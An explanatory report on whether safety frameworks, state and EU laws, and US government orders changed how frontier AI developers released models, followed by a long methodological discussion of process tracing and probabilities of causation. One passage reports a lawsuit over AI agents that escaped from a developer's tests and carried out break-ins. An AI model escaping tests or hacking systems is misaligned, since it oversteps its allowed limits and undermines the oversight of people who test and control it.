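# Did rules change what frontier AI developers released? Tracing safeguards and delays to frameworks, laws and government orders

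## Which decisions, and which rules, are in question?

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Since 2025 they have released several models with added protections against misuse, offered some only to a few selected customers, and delayed or withdrawn a few. The number of rules also grew over the same period. The companies wrote and rewrote their own safety policies, while California, New York and the European Union brought in laws. In 2026 the US government began to intervene in individual releases. A company can have its own reasons for holding back a dangerous product, so the timing alone does not show that the rules caused the caution.

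Two decisions by Anthropic show how much the cases can differ. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections stricter than any it had used before. Its own policy called for these protections once it could no longer rule out that a model would give real help with weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had reached that point. On June 12, 2026, it disabled two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. The US government had ordered Anthropic that afternoon to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

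The June order is the easier case to interpret. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would comply with the order and that it disagreed with it. Hardly anything else could have made the models unavailable that evening. But the case shows the effect of a direct command, and most rules for AI developers are not direct commands. The May 2025 decision is more typical but much harder to interpret, because Anthropic followed a rule that it had written and could have rewritten. The rule may have made the difference, or the people who worried enough about weapons to write it might have added the same protections anyway.

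### Thresholds, and why biology came first

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give anyone with a basic technical background in the field meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without a human. High capability requires safeguards before release.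 Critical capability also requires them during development, and OpenAI undertakes to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

A safeguard limits misuse or theft of a model, and ASL-3 includes both kinds. Anthropic limits misuse with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It limits theft by restricting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights take up so much data that copying them out would take a long time, and the unusual traffic would reveal the attempt. Developers report their tests and safeguards, and often their reasons for release, in a system card published with the model.

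Biology was the first field in which a threshold changed what a developer released. As late as April 2025, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic had deployed every model before Claude Opus 4 under the weaker ASL-2 protections. OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track closely help explain why biology came first. The company looks for measurable abilities with a plausible path to severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), where the harm was out of reach without frontier AI and cannot be undone. Language models can supply expert knowledge and help with laboratory work, and testers can check how well they do so. Nuclear weapons are at least as destructive, but OpenAI left them among the capabilities that it only researches, and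 noted that classified information complicates the work. Cybersecurity became prominent later, and the government interventions of June 2026 were about hacking.

### What kinds of rule there are, and who can enforce them

A requirement here means any rule or instruction for a developer, from its own policy to a government order. Requirements vary greatly in how binding they are.

A company is bound by its own safety framework only for as long as it chooses to be. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, one of them a comprehensive rewrite. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month Claude Opus 4 was released, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover attacks by sophisticated insiders. Earlier, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished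 a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The frameworks themselves don't let any outsider fine a company for breaking its commitments, and the checks are internal. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

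California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives the state a hold on such promises. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 and it came into force on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers": companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, such a company must

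- write, publish and comply with a framework that covers its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews both when deciding to deploy a model;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, for which a system card will do;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
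- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though the ban spares reasonable statements made in good faith.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class.

SB 53 holds developers to the frameworks they publish. It sets no capability threshold of its own, requires no particular safeguard and doesn't let the state block a release. A developer that finds its framework too strict can loosen it and explain why. The law also doesn't stop a company from publishing a modest framework to comply and keeping a more ambitious policy alongside it. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily as "an industry best practice". So the law's most likely effect is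 to keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, which is hard to observe in any single release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It requires large developers to publish a safety protocol, assess and reduce severe risks, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regimes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an early version also required outside evaluation of models, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after fierce opposition. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet had to comply with it when releasing a model,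 although a developer may have acted with it in mind.

The European Union's rules are broader than any US state law in force, CSIS found, in the models, risks and kinds of harm they cover. Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has put duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act, and those that refuse must still show compliance some other way. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

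Official requests have no legal force, yet one of them visibly changed a release. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before any wider launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and added that this should not become the long-term default. No statute required OpenAI to comply and it faced no fine for refusing, but it had seen the same government shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. An executive order of June 2 also belongs in this category, since it set up only a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the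 government in advance.

A binding order leaves a developer the least discretion. Anthropic received an export control directive on June 12, and a US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier US use of export controls of this kind. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the department's controls, allows prison terms of up to 20 years for wilful violations, a much harsher penalty than any under SB 53.

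### Has anyone enforced the laws yet?

In July 2026, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) still listed the law's duties and penalty as enacted. In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of OpenAI's own safety commitments. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that it was confident it had complied.

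A much bigger case followed on November 16, 2026, when California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a series of break-ins by AI agents that had escaped from its tests (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance rather than SB 53. That law's reporting duty would be hard to apply to these events, since it covers a loss of control over a model only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Bonta does allege that OpenAI misled the public and failed to follow its own internal policies, which is the sort of conduct SB 53 addresses. The suit also concerns how OpenAI tested models, rather than a decision to release one.

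No penalties under SB 53 or EU fines under the duties for general-purpose models are publicly known so far. An executive order of December 2025 also created a federal task force to challenge the state laws in court. If these laws have affected releases, it is because of what developers expected, not because any were punished.

### From a rule to a release

For a safety framework, or a law that rests on one, the path from rule to release runs through several steps.

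1. The requirement ties a level of capability to a safeguard. OpenAI's framework, for instance, ties High capability in biology to protections against misuse and theft.
2. The developer tests the model, before release and often during training.
3. People at the company judge whether the results cross the threshold. Tests rarely settle this alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its series, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI placed it below Critical in cybersecurity.
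4. The developer builds the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough.
5. It releases the model, or restricts, delays or withdraws it.

Applying a rule involves discretion at nearly every step, and the outcome also depends heavily on how the rule treats doubt. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required the stronger standard unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so an inconclusive test could trigger it. A government order involves fewer steps. The order in June 2026 led directly to withdrawal, without Anthropic first judging whether a threshold had been met.

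Researchers study release decisions because they are more frequent than the catastrophes the rules are meant to prevent, and because they leave documents behind. SB 53, for example, concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents are so rare that a few years without one would be little evidence that the law worked.

| Date | Rule or case | Kind of requirement |
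| --- | --- | --- |
| September 19, 2023 | First version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Own framework |
| April 15, 2025 | Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Own framework |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 released with ASL-3 safeguards | Own framework |
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Statute, with a voluntary code |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 in force in California | Statute |
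| June 2, 2026 | US executive order on advance access to new models | Voluntary scheme |
| June 12, 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disabled; controls lifted June 30, Fable 5 back July 1 | Binding order |
| June 26, 2026 | GPT-5.6 limited to trusted partners; broad release July 9 | Official request |
| August 2, 2026 | European Commission can enforce the model duties | Statute |
| November 16, 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Older state law |
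| January 1, 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect in New York | Statute |

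## How can one decision be traced to a requirement?

Process tracing, a method from political science, tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each competing explanation should have left. For a decision about a frontier model, researchers can look for this evidence in policies with version histories, system cards, public statements, and occasionally a leak or a court filing. The method is useful because researchers cannot observe whether Anthropic would have added the same safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without its Responsible Scaling Policy. Statistics would not help much either, because only a handful of companies make such decisions and each model differs from the last in many ways.

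The term "process tracing" comes from cognitive psychology, where from about 1970 it meant studying the steps in people's thinking as they make a decision. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, applied it to historical cases in 1979. Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, illustrate the idea with dominoes. Someone walks into a room and finds fifty of them lying flat on a table. The first may have knocked over all the rest, but a gust of wind or a bump to the table could also have done it. The visitor can ask whether anyone heard them fall one after another, and can check which way each is lying. Beach and Pedersen (2013), in *Process Tracing Methods*, distinguish three uses of the method: testing a theory, building one, and explaining a particular outcome. Asking why a developer held back one model is an example of the third.

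Tracing a decision to a requirement mostly means establishing the steps between them, because neighbouring events are easier to connect than distant ones. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, gives the example of an autopsy. A severed jugular vein is enough to kill, and a knife wound was enough to sever the vein, so the wound was enough to kill. This reasoning works only if every link is sufficient or every link is necessary. Suppose nobody would have run a certain test without a safety framework, and a bad result on that test was sufficient for a safeguard. This does not show that the framework was necessary for the safeguard, because the developer might have added the safeguard for some other reason without running the test.

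### Four kinds of test

Stephen Van Evera's *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories* (1997) classifies evidence by how certain and how unique the underlying prediction is. A prediction is certain to the extent that the explanation must be false if the prediction fails, and unique to the extent that no other known explanation makes it. Bennett's *Process Tracing and Causal Inference* (2010) and Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) restate the four resulting tests in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. Passing a test is necessary if the explanation cannot be true without it, and sufficient if it establishes the explanation.

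| Test | Passing is necessary | Passing is sufficient | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The guard dog stayed quiet, so perhaps it knew the thief |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The suspect was in the state on the day of the murder |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | A witness saw the suspect holding a smoking gun just after the shooting |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | The bank's camera filmed the robbers' faces |

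The dog comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which Collier uses to teach the method, and the other examples are Van Evera's. A suspect who was out of the state is innocent, but passing this hoop test proves little because many people were in the state. A smoking gun strongly implicates a suspect, but its absence clears nobody because witnesses seldom see a murderer holding the weapon. The camera can show either guilt or innocence, but evidence this good is rarely available in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide for people who evaluate public programmes. Most of the evidence that historians and political scientists work with is straw in the wind.

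Several weaker tests together can sometimes be as conclusive as one doubly decisive test. In "Silver Blaze" a racehorse trainer has been killed by a savage blow to the head, and the suspects are a stranger who had been hanging around the stable, the trainer himself, and the horse. Someone in the trainer's household drugged the stable boy, which excludes the stranger. No man could shatter his own skull like that, which excludes the trainer. The clues pointing directly to the horse are weak, but it is the only suspect left. A researcher studying a release decision may likewise learn more by eliminating rival explanations (causes other than the requirement that could have produced the same decision) than by finding direct evidence for the requirement. This works only if the list of rival explanations is complete.

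Tests of the same type also vary in strength. Mahoney points out that passing a hoop test means more if the condition is rare, so having a key to the victim's safe is stronger evidence than being in the state. Failing a smoking-gun test counts for more if the evidence would normally be easy to find. Strength also depends on background knowledge. Bennett and Checkel note that a smoking gun in someone's hand proves less if the murder took place at a shooting range. In "Silver Blaze," searchers find an unusual surgical knife with the dead trainer. Collier treats it as a smoking gun or a straw in the wind, depending on how odd one thinks it is for a trainer to carry such a knife.

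### Putting numbers on the tests

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are stronger words than real evidence can support. Records contain mistakes, and somebody may always think of a new explanation. Many later writers therefore treat the tests as matters of degree and use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend this form of it:

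posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here H₁ is an explanation, such as "the framework led to the safeguard", H₂ is a rival, and E is a piece of evidence. The prior odds are the odds on H₁ against H₂ before anyone looks at E. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) builds the same logic into a model that combines evidence from within single cases with statistics across many. Its *Supplementary Materials* translate the older tests into likelihoods. In a perfect hoop test, the evidence has a probability of 1 if the explanation is true, and in a perfect smoking-gun test, it has a probability of 0 if the explanation is false.

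Real tests can change how likely it seems that a requirement caused a decision, but they don't prove it or rule it out. Suppose a researcher thinks a safeguard is equally likely to have come from a framework or from one other specific cause, and rules out any others. The researcher then looks for a memo in which an executive objects to the safeguard but accepts it because the framework requires it. Companies keep most memos private, so the chance of finding one is only 0.30 even if the framework was the cause. If the other cause was responsible, the chance is 0.03. Finding the memo multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.03 = 10, from 1:1 to 10:1, and raises the probability that the framework was the cause from 0.5 to about 0.91. Not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, and lowers the probability only to about 0.42.

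For a hoop test, take whether the safeguard meets the minimum standard in the framework. If the framework was the cause, it almost certainly will (0.95, allowing for errors in the record). If the rival was the cause, it may well do so anyway (0.60). A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and belief rises to about 0.61. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, and belief drops to 0.11. The same four results have different effects on researchers who start with different beliefs:

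| Result | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking gun found | 10 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Smoking gun absent | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Hoop test passed | 1.58 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Hoop test failed | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Humphreys and Jacobs stress that what a test shows depends on how likely the explanation was beforehand, because descriptions of the tests often leave this out. If an explanation already has very strong support from elsewhere, a failed hoop test is quite likely to be a false alarm. If nearly everyone near the scene is innocent, most of the people found holding smoking guns may be innocent too.

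Fairfield and Charman regard the four categories as unnecessary because all evidence lies on one scale. They measure its weight in decibels, as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The memo above has a weight of 10 decibels. They suggest calling evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. By that standard the memo is good evidence but far from decisive. The category names are still useful because they help a researcher decide whether to pay more attention to finding a trace or to failing to find one.

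### A checklist for release decisions

TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British centre that studies university access, advises evaluators to specify what they should observe if each hypothesis is true and if it is false. For decisions about AI models, two rival explanations come up almost every time. The developer may have feared the harm itself, or it may have expected the safeguard to increase sales, improve its reputation or reduce lawsuits. Six kinds of evidence help distinguish these motives from the effect of a requirement.

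1. *Timing.* Did the developer know of the rule, or at least expect it, before it decided? This is a hoop test, and an easy one, because the rules and the models' abilities have grown together since 2025. It is also worth checking whether the developer rewrote its rule shortly before the release, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025. In that case the planned release may have shaped the rule.

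2. *Match with the wording.* Does the safeguard follow the rule in details that nobody would choose for another reason? Any careful company might report safety incidents quickly. One that sets itself a deadline of exactly 15 days, the figure in SB 53, has probably been reading a statute. The more arbitrary the detail, the closer this comes to a smoking gun. It is much weaker for a company's own framework, where the same people may have written the rule and designed the safeguard.

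3. *Cost.* Did the developer give something up, for instance by launching late, turning away customers or blocking legitimate questions from biologists? A large cost counts against the commercial rival, at least if the company had no prospect of earning it back. It does little to separate a rule from fear of the harm, since a frightened company would pay as well.

4. *Recorded dissent.* Did anyone with influence want the opposite, and give way because of the rule? This is the nearest thing to a smoking gun in most cases, and the memo in the worked example is of this kind. Anthropic's public disagreement with the government order of June 2026 is another instance.

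5. *Treatment on either side of the threshold.* Did the developer protect a model just above the line much more heavily than a similar one just below it? A company acting only on fear would probably strengthen its protections gradually as its models became more dangerous. A rule with a threshold predicts a jump. The comparison is best when the two models are close in ability and release date, and even then the researcher has to check that no other difference explains the result. The developer usually decides for itself which side of the line a model falls on, so that judgement needs tracing too.

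6. *Reversal.* Did the restriction end when the rule did? Fable 5 came back the day after the government lifted its controls. A quick reversal is strong evidence unless the developer fixed the underlying problem in the same few days. A safeguard that stays in place proves little, because a company that has already paid to build a classifier may simply keep it.

A company's own framework is the hardest kind of requirement to test, because the fear that led the company to adopt it would also explain why a decision was well timed, closely matched the framework and placed a heavy burden on the company. Dissent and an abrupt change at the threshold are more useful evidence here, since they can show that the company went further because of the rule than it would have gone on its own judgement at the time.

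Missing evidence also needs interpreting, because it means more when a search would probably have found something. Bennett and Checkel give the example of the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after 2003. American forces searched for months and questioned officials who would have known, and a weapons programme would have left documents and physical remains, so finding nothing was convincing evidence that there was nothing to find. Outsiders don't have that kind of access to AI developers, so if they find no record of dissent at OpenAI or Google, it may only mean that nobody has published one.

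### Objections to the method

The likelihoods in the examples above are invented, as are most likelihoods in process tracing. No one has a hundred similar AI releases from which to calculate how often an executive's memo turns up. Fairfield and Charman accept that the numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", but defend them mainly as a way to find out where two researchers disagree. If one researcher puts the chance of finding the memo at 0.03 if the rival explanation is true, and the other puts it at 0.10, the first should end at 0.91 and the second at 0.75. They can then argue about the memo's likelihood. Researchers can also try several starting beliefs, or publish only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own.

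A clue can be informative even when its probabilities are known only very roughly. Humphreys and Jacobs give the example of a clue that has a 10% chance of appearing if an explanation is false and an unknown chance, anywhere from 0 to 100%, if the explanation is true. The unknown chance averages 50%, so the clue favours the explanation by five to one, and someone who started at even odds would now give the explanation a probability of about 0.83. The objection is a good reason not to take the second decimal place seriously, but a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the result, provided that reasonable people agree on which explanation makes the evidence more likely.

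Analysts may also choose the traces after seeing them. Someone who has read a system card can easily decide that their favoured explanation predicted exactly what it contains. Bennett and Checkel recommend setting out every explanation's predictions in advance and testing the favoured one as rigorously as the others. If the evidence suggests a new explanation, it needs testing against fresh evidence, which can come from the same case if it is independent of whatever prompted the idea. Checkel once used interviews and documents to predict how officials in international organisations influenced each other in closed meetings, and the minutes matched his predictions when they became public. Researchers could still do something similar for AI companies by writing down now what they expect to find in internal documents, which court cases such as California's against OpenAI may make public. For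 the releases of 2025, though, everyone already knows the outcome and much of the public record, so this protection is only partial.

A system card, a company blog post and a news story quoting a spokesperson can all go back to the same few people, so they may provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose five weak clues each favour the framework by 1.5 to 1. If they are independent, together they favour it by about 7.6 to 1, and belief rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If they all repeat a single statement, they count as only one clue, and belief rises only to 0.60. Fairfield and Charman recommend judging each new item in light of everything already counted, for example by asking how surprising the blog post would be to someone who had read the system card.

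They also include the source in the definition of the evidence. Here, the evidence is that a company said its policy required the safeguard, not that the policy actually required it. In their example, a president's adviser says that the president's public appeals won over Congress. The adviser might well say the same thing if the real reason was bribery, so the statement is weaker evidence for public appeals over bribery than it first seems.

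Leaving out a rival explanation is the most damaging mistake. Fairfield and Charman imagine finding suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. They therefore compare an explanation with named rivals, never with just "not A", which could mean almost anything. If a new rival appears later, the calculation has to be redone. Bennett and Checkel suggest collecting candidate explanations from specialists, journalists and the participants themselves, then checking for missing categories, such as material power, institutional constraints and social norms. No list is certain to be complete, which is one reason never to put the probability of an explanation at 100%.

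Rival explanations can also both be true. Anthropic could have followed its policy and feared the weapons at the same time. The four tests in their original form assume that only one explanation is correct, but Collier added a note in 2019 saying that explanations can overlap or combine. One solution is to divide the possibilities into, for example, "mainly the rule", "both about equally" and "mainly fear". These hypotheses exclude each other, although the borders between them are hard to define.

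Even a perfect account of people's motives would not settle whether a rule caused a decision. The political scientist Dowding argues that evidence for or against a hypothesis about a single case always involves claims about what would have happened under other conditions. A memo can show that the executives followed the rule without showing whether they would have added the safeguard anyway. The figures of 0.91 and 0.61 above are degrees of belief in an explanation, not the bounds that statisticians can place on the probability that one event caused another.

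### Contribution analysis

Evaluators of public programmes often settle for a weaker claim. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis around 2000 for programmes with no comparison group and many other influences on the result. The evaluator first writes down each step by which the programme should lead to the result, along with its assumptions and risks. The evaluator then gathers evidence for each step and for the other influences, and combines it into a "contribution story". After identifying the story's weak points, the evaluator collects more evidence on them and revises the story.

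Mayne considers the claim reasonable if the programme was carried out as planned, the expected steps followed, and the evaluator examined other influences and either ruled them out or acknowledged their share. Mayne later worked with Barbara Befani to combine this approach with process tracing, so that evaluators apply tests like those above to each step.

Contribution analysis of an AI developer would check that the company took each step from rule to release, from testing the model to building the matching safeguards. If it did, and the analyst has accounted for the company's other motives, the framework contributed to the decision, though perhaps only by organising work that staff would have done anyway.

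## What does "it would have happened anyway" mean?

The claim that a developer would have added a safeguard anyway can be about whether it would have added the safeguard at all, when it would have done so, how strong the safeguard would have been, or how long it would have lasted. A rule can greatly affect one of these without affecting another.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety framework requires a classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions, and the company launches a model with one on March 1. Without the framework, it would have launched the model on the same day with no classifier, then added a weaker one on June 1 after customers complained.

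| Question | With the framework | Without it | Did the framework matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there ever a classifier? | Yes | Yes | No |
| When does it start? | March 1 | June 1 | Yes, by three months |
| How strong is it? | Blocks 95% of dangerous requests | Blocks 80% | Yes |
| How long does it last? | Until the model retires, two years after launch | The same | No |

This model would have had a classifier anyway. But if people make 1,000 dangerous requests a month, 1,200 get through over the two years with the framework and 7,200 without it. Nearly half of that difference arises in the first three months.

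British officials use similar questions to judge public spending. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) covers whether a project makes something happen at all, earlier, on a larger scale or to a higher standard, and how long the benefits persist. It uses "deadweight" to mean whatever would have happened without the project. In one of its examples, employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 jobs over ten years. Employment would have reached 15,000 without the project, so the project added 5,000 jobs, not the full 12,000. If employment would otherwise have fallen to 5,000, the project added 15,000.

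Comparing Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic's earlier, less protected models could overstate the effect of the company's policy, because a more capable model gives a company more reason to protect it even without a policy. The comparison could also understate the effect if competition would otherwise have pushed Anthropic to cut its safeguards.

According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a paper on epidemiological method, courts count something as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have come later or not at all. Yet the usual formulas for the share of disease due to an exposure miss cases that the exposure only brought forward. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of workers who would have developed asthma eventually but got it sooner because of an allergen at work. A count of releases with and without safeguards similarly misses safeguards that a rule only brought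 forward.

### The effect of a rule and the cause of one safeguard

Knowing what a rule does in general does not settle what it did in a particular case. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, call these two problems "effects of causes" and "causes of effects". Whether aspirin will help Ann's headache is a question about the effects of causes. Whether the aspirin she took is the reason her headache went away is a question about the causes of effects. Courts usually have to answer the second kind of question.

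Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, show how much the answers can differ, even with the same evidence. Suppose trials show that a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. At least two explanations fit the trial results. The medicine might help two thirds of children and harm the rest, in which case it certainly helped Ann. Or it might help one third and have no effect on the rest, in which case half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, and the chance that it helped Ann is one half.

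For an AI release, the probability of causation is the chance that the developer would not have added the safeguard without the rule, given that the rule applied and the developer did add it. Let a be the share of releases with the safeguard when the rule applies, and b the share when it does not. If chance alone decides which releases the rule covers, as in a randomised trial, then Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that

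max(0, (a − b)/a) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − b)/a)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the upper bound is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Counting shows where the numbers come from. Of 100 releases, 80 would have the safeguard under the rule and 50 without it, and at least two mixtures of releases fit those totals:

| What the developer would do | Lowest case | Highest case |
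| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the safeguard only under the rule | 30 | 50 |
| Add it either way | 50 | 30 |
| Add it only without the rule | 0 | 20 |
| Never add it | 20 | 0 |

Both columns have 80 safeguards under the rule, but the rule is responsible for 30 of them in one column and 50 in the other. The uncertainty comes entirely from releases where the rule leads the developer to leave out a safeguard it would otherwise have included. A company might, for instance, drop an unusual safeguard of its own because a law now gives it a shorter list to satisfy. If a rule never has this effect, the probability that it was responsible for a given safeguard is exactly 0.375.

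Courts have often asked whether an exposure at least doubles the rate of a disease. Tian and Pearl's lower bound supports finding causation more likely than not when the rate more than doubles, because if a is more than twice b, the probability of causation must be above one half. But a smaller increase doesn't rule out a probability above one half. Here the rule raises the rate by a factor of only 1.6, and the probability could still be as high as 0.625.

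Companies worried enough to adopt a strict safety framework would probably have added more safeguards than others even without one. Suppose that developers with a framework add the safeguard in 80 of 100 releases and would have done so in 70 without it, while other developers do so in 50. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the framework caused at least 30 of the 80 safeguards. If the framework never leads developers to omit a safeguard they would otherwise have added, the true number is 10, and the probability of causation is 10/80, or 0.125.

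### How much do the steps in between reveal?

Process tracing relies heavily on evidence about the steps between a rule and a decision, so it matters how far such evidence can narrow these bounds. Dawid and colleagues worked this out for a chain under better conditions than any real case offers: the cause acts only through the steps, nothing outside the chain disturbs them, and researchers know how strongly each step affects the next.

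The gain is small if all the steps are alike. In Ann's case, the bounds start at 0.5 and 1, and confirming infinitely many steps raises the lower bound only to 0.58. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the formulas narrow the range from 0.375–0.625 to about 0.42–0.60.

Evidence about a single step can be more informative if the step is in the right place in the causal chain. Suppose developers run a certain test only because the rule requires it, and the test always leads to the safeguard. If the record shows that the developer ran the test, the probability of causation is exactly 1 − b, or 0.5. No evidence about steps can raise the lower bound above that, because half of all releases would have had the safeguard without the rule or the test. If the developer never ran the test, the probability is zero. Evidence about steps can therefore rule out a causal claim (a failed hoop test), but it can't confirm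 one (a smoking gun).

Evidence from the middle of a causal chain is usually the most useful. Dawid and colleagues imagine 121 dominoes in a row, where the fall of each raises the chance that the next will fall from 0.005 to 0.995. If the first and last have fallen, the lower bound on the probability that the first brought down the last is 0.461. Learning that the second fell raises the bound only to 0.463, because its fall was already expected, but learning that the 61st fell raises it to 0.501. For a release, this suggests spending less effort on proving that a company knew its own policy and more on examining how it judged the test results, though real steps differ from one another much more than dominoes do.

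Evidence about the conditions under which a rule works can narrow the bounds further, and sometimes settles the question. Recorded dissent is valuable because it bears on what this particular company would have done without the rule.

All of this assumes that a and b are known. For frontier AI neither is, because the releases are too few and too different from one another. Frameworks are already standard among the major developers, so few comparable releases remain for estimating b. Statutes don't create a comparison group either, because they apply to every large developer at once, and releases from before the rules involved weaker models. Even the estimate of a depends on which safeguards count as the same. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) show in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* that even the best possible evidence on general effects leaves some uncertainty about the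 cause of a single outcome.

The formula also treats a safeguard as either present or absent. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved the tightest possible bounds for causes and outcomes with any number of levels, so researchers could apply the same reasoning to no classifier, a weak one and a strong one. They would need the rate of each, and no one has all of those rates.

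### When two causes are each enough

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it. An example is a house burned down by two merged fires, either of which could have destroyed it alone. Lawyers usually ask whether the damage would have occurred "but for" the cause in question. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the damage.

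In a case of pre-emption, the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives. Under the but-for test, the first fire is still not a cause, since the second would have done the same damage, but here the first fire is obviously responsible. Wright and Puppe (2016) use both cases in *Causation* to argue that the test works only when there is no competing cause.

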